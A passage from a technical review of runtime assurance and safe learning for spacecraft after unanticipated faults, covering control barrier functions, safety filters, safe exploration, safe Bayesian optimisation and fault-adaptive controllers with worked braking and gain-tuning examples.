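
In a proof, a safe set is a forward invariant set whose states all satisfy the constraints. Its size depends on both the controller and the actuators.

With explicit monitoring, engineers calculate the safe set on the ground and store it as a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. The onboard check is quick, but finding h can be intractable for a complex vehicle, and the resulting set may be much smaller than necessary.

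Look-ahead monitoring simulates the backup controller on board, starting from the state that the proposed command would produce. The software accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a backup set, which is a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a standstill at a distance. This avoids the hard calculation on the ground, but the longer the simulation runs, the more it magnifies errors in the measurements and the model.

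Either kind of monitoring can work with a safety filter instead of a switch. A filter changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) defines one system for each of the four combinations and compares their computing times. Hobbs and colleagues simulated all four on a craft whose primary controller accelerates straight at an obstacle, and all four kept the craft within nearly the same set of states. The switches jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters changed the command gradually and kept the craft slightly further from the obstacle. Similar guards have since flown in orbit, including the Safety Cage on the small satellite InnoCube. Researchers also use filters while a network is training.

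### Control barrier functions

Most filters rest on a condition that the software can check at a single instant. Let the state x change at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion without control and g describes the effect of the command u. Let h be a smooth function that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, the actuators can deliver some command that satisfies

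h′ = ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

Engineers choose the function α, which is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A common choice is κh, where κ is a positive constant. Inside the set, h may fall, but the maximum rate allowed shrinks to zero as the vehicle nears the edge. At the edge, h cannot fall, so a controller that always satisfies the condition keeps a vehicle that starts in the set inside it. The set is then called forward invariant.

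The filter then picks the nearest safe command:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U, subject to the condition above,

where u_des is the primary controller's command and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation that software can solve in real time.

### A braking example

Let a craft close at speed v on a boundary at distance d, and let u be its braking, which cannot exceed a. Then d′ = −v and v′ = −u. At full braking the craft needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe while v² ≤ 2ad. That gives the barrier function

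h = 2ad − v²,

which changes at the rate

h′ = −2av + 2vu = 2v(u − a).

With α(h) = κh, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ a − κh/(2v).

If the primary controller already brakes at least this hard, the filter passes its command. Otherwise, the filter commands this much braking. On the edge of the set, where h = 0, it commands full braking, and inside the set it never commands more than the thrusters are supposed to deliver.

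If a = 0.01 m/s² and d = 50 m, the speed limit is 1 m/s. The constant κ determines how early the filter intervenes. A craft that coasts in at 1 m/s starts braking at 60 m if κ is 0.1 per second, and at 100 m if κ is 0.02 per second.

If the barrier function were distance alone, h = d, the filter would have nothing to adjust, because the rate of change of h would be −v, which does not contain the command u. The usual remedy is to differentiate again until u appears. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Non-greedy Control Barrier Functions* (Wijayatunga, Linares and Armellin, 2026) lists this problem among five weaknesses of standard filters near other spacecraft, along with thrust limits, commands that stay fixed between updates, short-sighted use of fuel, and uncertainty about the model.

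### The same craft with half its thrust

Now suppose that a fault halves the thrust and nobody notices. The craft is 50 m away and closing at 1 m/s, exactly at the limit. The filter commands full braking, but the thrusters deliver only 0.005 m/s². The craft needs 100 m to stop and has 50. Its speed at the boundary is

√(1² − 2 × 0.005 × 50) ≈ 0.71 m/s,

and it gets there in about 59 seconds. If the fault had reversed the thrust instead, full braking would have accelerated the craft to 1.41 m/s.

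The central difficulty with runtime assurance after an unanticipated fault is that the safety filter depends on a model of the spacecraft, and the fault may have made that model inaccurate. The filter can then work as designed and issue a command that would have saved a healthy craft but may not save the faulty one. Hobbs and colleagues say that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. A wrong model can also make a filter block a manoeuvre that would have saved the vehicle.

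Detecting the fault quickly would not solve the problem. During full braking, the gap between measured and predicted speed grows by 5 mm/s every second, so a sensor accurate to 2 mm/s would reveal the fault almost at once. But halving the thrust lowers the speed limit at 50 m to 0.71 m/s, so any craft closing at between 0.71 and 1 m/s at that distance left the safe set when the fault occurred. No braking command can stop it in time, though it might still steer sideways, which this one-dimensional example ignores.

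A filter that interferes as little as possible tends to delay the discovery of weak thrusters. A switch that waits for the limit first fires the thrusters at 50 m. The filter with κ = 0.02 starts braking gently at 100 m and commands more thrust as the craft fails to slow down. Even if the software never recognises the fault, the craft crosses at about 0.56 m/s instead of 0.71 m/s. By 80 m it has slowed by about 2 cm/s, while the model predicts nearly 4 cm/s, and good sensors can detect that difference. Early, gentle braking is less efficient on a healthy craft, but it also tests the thrusters.

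### Margins, and limits that need no thrust

The most direct reply is to design the filter for a weaker vehicle. Engineers add an unknown disturbance w to the motion and require

∇h·(f + g₁u + g₂w) + α(h) ≥ 0 for every w in a set W.

If W is a polygon or its equivalent in higher dimensions, the software only needs to check its corners. In the braking example, a push of up to w̄ towards the boundary reduces the usable braking to a − w̄, so the barrier becomes h = 2(a − w̄)d − v². The same approach covers a loss of thrust if the filter also scales up its commands to allow for weak thrusters.

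| Braking that the barrier counts on | Speed limit at 50 m | Result if thrust halves at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 m/s² | 1.00 m/s | Crosses at 0.71 m/s |
| 0.008 m/s² | 0.89 m/s | Crosses at 0.55 m/s |
| 0.005 m/s² | 0.71 m/s | Stops at the boundary |
| 0.0025 m/s² | 0.50 m/s | Stops short of the boundary |

The margin keeps the craft safe after any loss it covers, but the craft has to fly more slowly throughout the mission, even when nothing is wrong. The margin also cannot cover every loss, because a barrier that assumes no braking at all forbids any approach.

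A craft can survive a complete loss of thrust only if its path is safe without thrust. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulate 12 kg satellites that inspect another spacecraft. Each satellite must stay on a path where, if its thrusters stopped at any moment, it would drift for 500 seconds without hitting the target or another satellite. That is about a twelfth of the 102-minute orbit, and only an unlimited drift time would guarantee permanent safety. In the standard model, a satellite can follow some elliptical paths around the target indefinitely without thrust, but a craft that has to dock must eventually head toward its target.

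A limit on spin can also hold without working actuators. Hobbs and colleagues cap the energy of rotation with the barrier h = K − ωᵀJω, where ω is the rotation rate, J the inertia matrix and K a constant. This energy stays constant when there is no torque, so a spacecraft whose wheels stop responding stays under the cap. Like the standard stability proofs, this guarantee fails if there is a sign error.

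### Thrust limits and estimation error

A barrier function must always leave at least one command that the thrusters can deliver. That was easy to arrange in one dimension, but it is hard for a spacecraft with several axes and limits. Backup-based barriers avoid the problem by constructing the safe set on board. Let φ(τ, x) be the state after the backup controller has run for a time τ from state x. Then x counts as safe if

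h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0,

where h ≥ 0 expresses the safety limits and h_b ≥ 0 defines the backup set. The filter allows only commands that keep both conditions true. With a suitable α it cannot run out of options, because the backup controller's own command always qualifies. In the braking example the backup is full braking, and the simulation has to cover at least 100 seconds if the craft is closing at 1 m/s.

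Hobbs and colleagues point out that, after a fault, this method lets the software correct a parameter in its simulation without recalculating an explicit safe set. But if the craft is already outside the safe set implied by the corrected simulation, the method no longer guarantees a safe command.

The filter also has to know the vehicle's state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to states that the software can only estimate. The extended filter surrounds the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, and requires the whole tube to stay safe. In the braking example, if the distance estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 m and the speed estimate by at most 2 mm/s, the predicted position after 100 seconds is wrong by at most 0.1 + 0.002 × 100 = 0.3 m. That allowance is small, but for general nonlinear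 vehicles, one of the paper's bounds grows exponentially with the length of the simulation and can become too wide to use.

The proof assumes an accurate model of the vehicle. Related papers by the same researchers allow for disturbances but assume that the software knows the state perfectly. Damage may break both assumptions, because the estimator also relies on a model of the vehicle's motion. Suppose an estimator receives only distance measurements and corrects its errors with a response time of ten seconds. If half the thrust disappears unnoticed, its estimate of the closing speed during full braking settles 0.1 m/s too low, which is fifty times the error the tube allowed for.

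### Barriers that change in flight

Margins would cost less if the software could reduce them as it learned about the vehicle. One approach borrows the cancellation used in adaptive control laws. Suppose that a constant, unknown push w acts towards the boundary, so v′ = w − u. Let h = 2a₁d − v², with a₁ smaller than a, and subtract a cushion for the error in the estimate ŵ:

H = h − (w − ŵ)²/(2γ).

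If the software updates the estimate by ŵ′ = 2γv, the unknown w cancels and

H′ = 2v(u − a₁ − ŵ).

Braking at a₁ + ŵ or harder keeps H from falling. A craft that starts with H ≥ 0 therefore never crosses the boundary, as long as its thrusters can deliver that much braking.

In this example, however, the adaptive barrier is worse than a fixed margin. The estimate rises by 2γ for every metre travelled, whether or not anything is pushing the craft. With a push of at most 0.005 m/s², an initial estimate of zero, a₁ = 0.0075 m/s² and γ = 0.000025 per second squared, the estimate rises by 0.0025 m/s² over 50 m, which uses up the remaining thrust. The cushion lowers the initial speed limit to 0.5 m/s. A fixed margin for the same push allows 0.71 m/s, and no choice of a₁ and γ lets the adaptive barrier match that.

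Adaptation can still make robust filters less cautious, and van Wijk and colleagues cite work that uses it for this purpose. A more promising approach uses measurements to narrow the range of possible faults. Let the real braking be bu, where b is the unknown effectiveness of the thrusters, and let b_min be the lowest value consistent with the data so far. The barrier

h = 2b_min ad − v²

is then safe for every remaining possibility, if the filter also assumes the worst case when it chooses how hard to brake.

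Suppose the software starts with b_min = 0.25, which gives a speed limit of 0.50 m/s at 50 m. The craft then brakes fully for ten seconds, and each speed reading is accurate to within 2 mm/s. The change in speed determines b to within 0.04. If half the thrust is gone, b_min can rise to at least 0.42 and the speed limit to at least 0.65 m/s. If the thrusters are healthy, the speed limit can rise to at least 0.96 m/s. A one-second burn would determine b only to within 0.4, which is almost useless. The benefit therefore depends on how much testing the craft can safely do.

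As with projection, the guarantee holds only if the true b lies in the range engineers chose beforehand and does not change while the software learns.

Wijayatunga and colleagues keep the filter's barrier fixed and adjust its α functions, which control how cautiously the filter acts. They train a network by trial and error in simulation, then freeze it and use it to set these functions at each step. Mass, thrust and other properties vary by up to 10% between runs, and the network does not receive their values as inputs. In simulated docking with a spinning target, a network with memory raised the share of safe runs only slightly, from 96.9% with fixed settings to 97.3%. It cut average fuel use, measured as total change in speed, from 8.2 to 6.2 m/s. About 3 runs in 100 still broke a limit, even though these variations in the vehicle were much smaller than the loss of half the thrust.

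The inspection task produced more varied results. Fixed settings kept every run safe, but fuel use averaged 289 m/s. The network with memory also kept every run safe and used only 3.9 m/s, but its average inspection score fell from nearly 100% to 85%. A network without memory kept only 88.4% of runs safe. Runtime assurance is appealing partly because engineers can verify the guard separately from a learned controller, and they lose some of that advantage when the guard itself contains a learned component.

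### Sampled commands and conflicting limits

The barrier condition assumes that software can change a command at any time, but a spacecraft usually holds each command until the next update. Suppose a craft coasts at 1 m/s and a monitor checks only the craft's current state, once every ten seconds. One check may come just before the craft reaches the 50 m limit, and the next when it is at 40 m. Even with healthy thrusters and full braking from 40 m, the craft would cross the boundary at 0.45 m/s.

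A look-ahead monitor can avoid this by testing the state at the end of the interval. A filter can require a margin between updates:

h′ + α(h) ≥ LTΔ,

where T is the time between updates, Δ bounds how fast the state can change, and L bounds how strongly the left side depends on the state. Slow updates need a large margin, which leaves less room to manoeuvre. Wijayatunga and colleagues reduce the computing cost by replacing the exact functions with polynomials. Their bounds strictly apply to the polynomials and not to the original functions. They found no violations of the bounds in extensive simulation, which is encouraging but does not prove that the bounds always hold.

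Limits can also conflict. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, design a filter for a small satellite that must point its antenna at the ground during scheduled contacts, keep certain directions out of view, charge its battery and avoid overheating. Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, so the optimisation has no solution. They therefore give the less important limits slack variables δᵢ, though at least one limit must stay strict. These variables let the filter relax limit i with a penalty of pᵢδᵢ². With pᵢ around 10¹², it does so only when no command satisfies every limit.

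Engineers choose those priorities for a healthy satellite. A failed wheel leaves fewer available commands, which makes conflicts more likely. A fault may also change which limit matters most. With a damaged battery, for example, charging may be more urgent than the next contact.

Dunlap and colleagues limit fuel use to 20 m/s of delta-v but leave this limit out of the safe set, because a filter that had to save fuel could not enforce the other limits. In their simulations of several satellites flying together, they found no case where a central filter failed to keep the whole group safe, but separate filters on each satellite sometimes failed.

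If the optimisation still finds no command, the software needs a fallback, such as the backup controller that Hobbs and colleagues recommend having ready. That controller may not work on a damaged spacecraft either, since engineers will usually have verified it on the undamaged vehicle.

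## What theory requires for safe experiments on the vehicle itself

Software has to move a damaged vehicle to learn about it. Research on safe exploration studies which movements a learner may try before it knows which ones are dangerous. Its theorems guarantee that if engineers can supply certain facts in advance, the learner will make no unsafe trial, or will make one only with a small probability that the engineers choose.

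### Keeping a way back

The proofs behind many learning algorithms assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, reject that assumption for physical systems. They give the example of novice model helicopter pilots, who at first fly low enough to land safely by cutting the power. Their rule allows a plan only if a learner told to stop at an unpredictable time could return to its starting state with probability at least δ.

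Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return plan that works with probability δ across all the possible models. Having a separate recovery for each model is not enough when the spacecraft can't tell which model is correct. For example, if a fault has reversed one of two reaction wheels and nobody knows which, each case has its own recovery, but a spacecraft that must commit to one has only an even chance of slowing down. Checking the requirement exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check in seconds, but it also rejects some safe plans.

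In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights measured from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. With an ordinary exploration algorithm, it soon got stuck in one. With a required return probability of 98%, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain before the run ended as it did with the ordinary algorithm, and with 70% about eleven times as much. No exploration plan met a requirement of 100%. Even the 98% requirement allows a 2% chance that the rover cannot return, which is high for the only vehicle on a mission.

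*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) starts from a small region that engineers already know to be safe and expands it. It assumes a limit L on how fast safety can change with distance. If a visited state s′ has a safety value of at least l, then a state s at distance d from s′ has a safety value of at least l − Ld. The learner may visit s only if this lower bound is above the safety threshold, it can reach s in one step from the known safe region, and it can return through states whose lower bounds are also above the threshold.

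Their simulated rover explored a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares, at the coordinates Moldovan and Abbeel had used. It could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the software limited it to 25. The rover explored over 80% of the safe area without entering a crater in one corner of the map. When the researchers removed the requirement that it be able to get back, it soon reached a place with no safe way onward. The theorem guarantees safety over the whole run, but the test used a looser confidence factor, meant only to keep each step safe, so it illustrates the method more than it confirms the theorem.

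In both tests, the terrain was uncertain but the rover worked normally. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the result of every move is known. A damaged spacecraft is usually in familiar surroundings but behaves in unfamiliar ways, so the fault may have changed the return path itself.

### Choosing a controller gain

The same idea applies to tuning a controller, where the learner explores settings instead of places. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings in few trials, and safe Bayesian optimisation restricts which settings it may try. Most versions use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a score for every untested setting, with a margin of uncertainty.

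For example, a spacecraft might already be flying with a pointing controller gain of 1, with 1.5 and 2 as the other candidates. Each gain's score is how much better it performs in a short test than the worst acceptable result, so a negative score is unsafe.

Under the **prior**, which describes the scores before any trial, every score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of gains a and a′ have covariance k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)²/2). The scores of neighbouring gains therefore have a correlation of 0.88, and those of the two outer gains have a correlation of 0.61.

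Next comes a **measurement**. Gain 1 scores 1.5, with sensor noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1. After any number of trials, the estimate μ and its standard deviation s are

μ(a) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and s²(a) = k(a, a) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k,

where y lists the measured scores, K holds the covariances between tested gains, and k holds those between a and the tested gains.

The confidence interval runs from μ − 2s to μ + 2s, and the rule is to try only gains for which the interval's lower end is at least zero.

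| Gain | Estimate after one trial | Pessimistic estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.29 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.69 | No |

The software considers only allowed gains that could be the best or could make other gains allowable. It picks the most uncertain of these, which here is 1.5. If that gain scores 1.6, the pessimistic estimate for gain 2 rises to 0.65 and the software may try gain 2. If it scores 1.0, the estimate is −0.24 and gain 2 stays forbidden.

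Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used this method on a real drone in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They started with two poor but stable gains and let the software choose among 10,000 combinations. It found much better gains, and none of the 30 five-second trials fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with a combination that makes the drone unstable. These trials are good evidence that the method can work on hardware, but even if they were independent, they would not rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

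### Where the guarantee comes from

The factor of 2 in the interval is only a convention. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found that all the earlier implementations they knew of used a constant like this, and that doing so voids the theoretical guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function sometimes fell outside the interval even in fairly benign cases.

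A valid factor depends on an upper limit on the true function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is relative to the prior. Engineers do not think in terms of this norm, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind these results, reports no practically relevant example of anyone deriving such a limit from realistic engineering knowledge.

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on two simpler facts: the noise never exceeds E, and the score never changes faster than L per unit of gain. A measured score y at gain a then allows gain a′ if

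y − E − L|a − a′| ≥ 0.

With E = 0.2 and L = 2, the first trial above gives 0.3 for gain 1.5 and −0.7 for gain 2, so gain 1.5 still passes and gain 2 still fails. With L = 1, gain 2 would have passed at once. The method's safety now depends on L, which Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking from physics or detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and instead estimates the norm from data. The proposal by Fiedler and colleagues is more usable for a healthy spacecraft with a good simulator, but a damaged spacecraft no longer matches its simulator.

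### Limiting the plan or the target

A predictive safety filter checks each command rather than a whole trial in advance, as safe Bayesian optimisation does. The filter searches for a short plan whose first command is as close as possible to the one the learner proposes. The plan must stay within all limits and end in a known safe set for every model still consistent with the data. If the search fails at the next step, the software follows the rest of the previous plan, which it has already checked. Unlike the backup-based barriers described earlier, this filter can compute a new path to the safe set each time.

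*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a learner with this kind of pessimistic planning can explore safely until its model reaches a chosen accuracy, in a limited number of rounds. The learner seeks out movements whose results it cannot yet predict well. As data accumulate, it discards models that do not fit, and the known safe set can grow. The proof assumes that the learner starts with a known safe set and that the true model is among its candidates. A sudden fault can change the vehicle so that it matches a model the learner has already discarded, and then neither the new plan nor the old one can be relied on to return it to safety.

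A reference governor leaves the commands alone and limits the target that a trusted controller has to follow. If the operator asks for position r and the present target is v, the governor sets

new target = v + κ(r − v),

with the largest κ between 0 and 1 that keeps the vehicle within its limits. A learning reference governor finds out from experience how large κ can be.

In *Learning to Satisfy Constraints in Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Maneuvering*, Ikeya, Liu and colleagues simulated a governor, software that limits how far the controller's target may move at a time. The simulated spacecraft has a mass of 100 kg and approaches another from 300 metres away. Its thrust must not exceed 1.5 newtons, and it must stay inside a narrow approach cone. At first the governor assumes that each metre of target movement adds at most 0.00014 m/s² of acceleration. The thrust limit corresponds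 to 0.015 m/s², so when the spacecraft is at rest, the target may move by at most 0.015/0.00014 ≈ 107 metres at a time. After each move the governor records the largest response, which lets it restrict similar moves less.

The controller alone reached the other spacecraft quickly but broke both limits. Adding the governor kept it within both limits during and after learning. Ikeya and colleagues judge that about 10 hours of learning is enough in practice. Learning used propellant, and so did the faster manoeuvres it made possible.

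They estimated L by sampling 80 cases in simulation, which gave a minimum of 0.0000855, and then chose a larger value as a precaution. This leaves some margin for a fault. If the sampled minimum is right, a first step of 107 metres needs at most about 0.9 newtons, so it would still be feasible if the thruster had lost up to 39% of its maximum force. The margin is smaller if the fault occurs after training, because a trained governor allows moves that bring the thrust closer to the 1.5-newton maximum.

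### Learning the dynamics of a captured object

A spacecraft that captures a defunct satellite faces a problem much like damage because its mass and inertia change suddenly by an unknown amount. *Attitude Takeover Control for Noncooperative Space Targets Based on Gaussian Processes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a 1,080 kg servicer holding a 75 kg satellite that opposes it by applying torque to hold its old attitude. A trusted controller with fixed gains steers for the first 50 seconds while the software collects 500 measurements. A Gaussian process then predicts the unknown torque, the controller cancels it, and the software keeps updating the prediction in flight. The controller raises its feedback gains where the prediction is uncertain.

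At 150 seconds the researchers commanded a turn to an attitude far from the training data and added a varying external torque. The pair oscillated around the new attitude with the fixed controller, and also with a Gaussian process frozen after the first 50 seconds, but the error stayed small with online updates. In most of 500 further runs with random masses, spins and settings, the final attitude error was roughly one degree or less. Each update took 3.3 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 100 milliseconds available, but a flight processor is far slower.

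Liu and colleagues also prove that the attitude error eventually stays within a bound with probability (1 − δ)³, or about 86% if δ is 0.05. The bound applies only once the spacecraft has settled, so the spacecraft could still point somewhere harmful before then. The method runs no deliberate experiments and learns only from what the trusted controller happens to do, so its most important assumption is about those first 50 seconds.

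In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) use data to build a shield, a list of permitted actions for every state. Their software learns how each action changes the state, divides the possible states into cells, bounds the probability of moving between cells, and removes actions whose risk of breaking a limit could reach 5%. They tested the shield on a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 35 operating modes. When actions were chosen at random, all 1,000 simulated satellites failed without the shield, and all survived ten orbits with it.

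This method is still far from usable after a fault. The software needed 125,000 one-minute samples in each mode, the equivalent of more than eight years of flight, and 17 hours to build the model. Even then, the shield guaranteed safety only for the next two minutes. When Reed and Lahijanian looked for actions that were safe for all time, the software could not certify any.

### What a sudden fault does to the assumptions

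All these methods need a safe starting point, such as a stable gain, a resting position or a trusted controller, and a fault can remove it. For example, suppose a pointing error x obeys x′(t) = −gx(t − τ), where g is the gain and τ is a delay in the loop. The error dies out only if gτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, all three gains in the worked example (1, 1.5 and 2) are stable. If a computer fault raises the delay to 1 second, a gain of 1 is still stable, a gain of 1.5 is barely stable, and a gain of 2 makes the error grow. If the delay rises to 2 seconds, none of the three is stable and the learner has no safe first trial.

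The smoothness limit L bounds how much the score can differ between gains on one vehicle, but not how much the score of a single gain can change from one day to the next. In the case with a 1-second delay, records from before the fault still give gain 2 a pessimistic estimate of 0.65, so the rule permits a trial that destabilises the spacecraft. A fault can also make the score more sensitive to the gain, which invalidates L even for fresh data, and noise from a damaged sensor can exceed the limit E.

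In a Gaussian process, the formula for s includes the settings that the software has tested but not the scores it measured, so a surprising result does not widen the interval. Suppose that gain 1 scored 1.5 before the fault and −1 after it. With only these two trials, the estimate is their average, about 0.25, and the pessimistic estimate is 0.11, so the rule classifies the gain as safe immediately after it has failed. Similarly, the controller of Liu and colleagues raises its gains in unfamiliar states, but a fault in a familiar state may not trigger this increase.

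Turchetta and colleagues keep only the overlap between each new interval and the earlier ones. In this example the two intervals do not overlap, which software could use as a fault alarm. When they do overlap, the method never shrinks the set of safe states, even though a fault usually requires it to shrink.

One remedy is to trust old measurements less. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) extends safe optimisation to functions that change over time by making the correlation depend on time as well as on the setting. In the example, once the first trial's correlation with the present falls to 0.9, it still supports gain 1 but no longer supports 1.5. At 0.5 it does not support gain 1 either. This works for wear or slow leaks, whose pace engineers can estimate. To handle a wheel that seizes in a second, the method would have to discount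 measurements so quickly that it would have almost no data to rely on, even before the fault.

The alternative is to detect the change and then discard the old data. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) consider such methods promising in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review covering 110 studies on hardware. But the software usually detects a change from the bad behaviour it causes. In a simulation in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), the dynamics switch abruptly, control worsens and the prediction error jumps before the software begins to adapt. Until then, the vehicle has to rely on the safety margin it had before the change.

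### Small trials under cautious assumptions

Defenders of onboard experiments can answer that pessimistic assumptions about the damaged vehicle make up for not knowing it well. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a conservative prior is usually not hard to find, unlike a perfect one. Engineers can assume more noise, a wider range of scores and less similarity between neighbouring settings. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) likewise finds that overestimating the bounds keeps the trials safe but slows the learning. Its method also requires each trial to end in a region from which the learner can start again.

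Caution adds surprisingly few trials in the worked example. With L = 2, a score of 1.5 and a noise limit of 0.2, the gain may change by 0.65 at a time, so the software can move from gain 1 to gain 2 in two trials if the scores stay high. With L = 8, the permitted change is only 0.16, and the same move takes seven trials. On a spacecraft, a small trial could be a brief thruster pulse or a turn of a few degrees. The ten-second burn in the earlier braking example was long enough to narrow the range of possible thrust considerably.

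This reply holds for many partial failures, where the old controller is still safe but slow. It does not help when the old controller has become unsafe, as when a fault reverses an actuator, because every small step then begins from a state that is already getting worse. The spacecraft can also run out of time. The governor in the rendezvous study changes its target every 500 seconds and needed about 10 hours to learn. The asteroid explorer's batteries would last two hours, which allows only 14 changes.

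*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) proposes a procedure that accounts for these limits. The software first locates the change, then probes within a small fixed budget, and finally decides for each task whether to go ahead or abstain. For a spacecraft, abstaining would normally mean entering safe mode, so this option depends on how well safe mode still works after the fault.

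## Simulation and laboratory tests of adaptation after faults

Engineers can do the dangerous part of the learning on the ground, where a simulated spacecraft can fail thousands of times without damaging hardware. In flight, a network with frozen weights then only has to identify the fault. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested a controller of this kind on reversed and weakened actuators in Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator.

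### Inferring a fault from recent motion

Shojaei's controller uses rapid motor adaptation, a method introduced in 2021 for a four-legged robot. Its usual form trains three networks in simulation. An encoder receives the true description of the fault, which only a simulator can supply, and compresses it into a short list of numbers, z. A policy network learns by trial and error to choose commands from the present state and z. An estimator then learns to predict z from recent commands and motion alone. Its training minimizes the error ‖ẑ − z‖² between its output ẑ and z over many simulated runs. In flight, the policy uses ẑ in place of z. The networks' weights stay fixed, so the controller adapts only through changes in ẑ.

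A simple fit shows how recent motion can reveal even a reversed actuator. Suppose that one axis delivers a torque bu when the controller commands u, with b unknown. If τᵢ is the torque that the measured rotation implies for command uᵢ, the best fit is

b̂ = Σ τᵢuᵢ / Σ uᵢ².

Suppose the last three commands are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.10 newton-metres, and the implied torques are −0.098, −0.053 and 0.101 newton-metres. The formula gives b̂ ≈ −1.00, so the actuator is working at full strength in the wrong direction. A fit to recent data can give an estimate of either sign, unlike the scalar adaptive law that diverged in this situation, which could only raise its estimate.

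The controller needs the estimate quickly. If this axis has a moment of inertia of 10 kg m², and the controller applies 0.10 newton-metres in the wrong direction for T seconds and then brakes with the same torque for as long, the spacecraft turns through 0.01T² radians before it stops. That is 0.6 degrees if the diagnosis takes one second and 57 degrees if it takes ten.

A recurrent network is another way to use recent history. It carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them. In meta-learning, engineers train the network on many versions of a vehicle so that it learns to adjust to whichever one it is controlling. Wijayatunga and colleagues used such a network to adjust the safety filter in their docking and inspection tests. Rapid motor adaptation makes learning easier by giving the estimator a correct answer to aim for during training, but the estimator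 learns only about quantities in the simulator's description of the fault.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) avoids inference by training ten controllers. One is for a healthy satellite, and the other nine each cover one combination of three possible wheel failures and three axes that the satellite might have to align. The controllers ran in simulation and on a real-time system based on ground models of a real spacecraft's components. With this approach, other software has to identify the failed wheel before the right controller can take over.

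### Recovery inside and outside the trained range

Within the range of faults that Shojaei used for training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of reversed-actuator faults and 94.4% of continuous-gain faults, in which the strength of the actuator's response can take any value in a range. The strongest classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the gain faults. A conventional controller with fixed gains and no information about faults scored 0%, as did a single network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward.

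A fixed-gain controller should fail when an actuator is reversed, but it often still works when one delivers half its torque. It scored zero, so the gain faults were probably severe or the test for recovery was strict. The classical adaptive controller is a more useful comparison, although the size of the gap depends on how carefully Shojaei tuned it.

A retrained version of the controller recovered from 57–67% of faults outside the trained range, so it failed six to eight times as often as the original did on gain faults inside the range. Adding four times more training data from the same range worsened the results outside it. Shojaei concludes that the variety of simulated faults, not the amount of data, determines how well the controller generalises. Plausibly, extra examples from one range lead the network to fit patterns that do not hold beyond it. Engineers with a fixed computing budget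 should therefore simulate less familiar faults before running more simulations of ordinary ones.

Sensor noise mattered much less. Performance stayed flat as Shojaei raised the simulated star-tracker noise to a level of 0.005.

### When a shield prevents recovery

Shojaei's controller operates under a shield, a form of runtime assurance, which enforces nine rules. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true, such as "the rotation rate always stays below its limit". Shojaei used Kind 2, a program that automatically proves properties of system models, to check that the shield's predictor is sound, meaning that it never classifies a command as safe when its model implies a violation.

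A sound shield can still stop a capable controller from recovering if it latches the spacecraft into safe hold. In the example above, suppose that the spacecraft starts on target and at rest, that the estimator needs five seconds to recognise the reversed actuator, and that the shield latches at a pointing error of 10 degrees. The controller starts braking after five seconds, when the error is 7 degrees. Without the shield, it would stop the spacecraft at about 14 degrees and then turn it back. But the error passes 10 degrees after about six seconds, and the shield replaces the controller even though the fault has already been identified. If the safe-hold controller assumes healthy actuators, it will push the wrong way.

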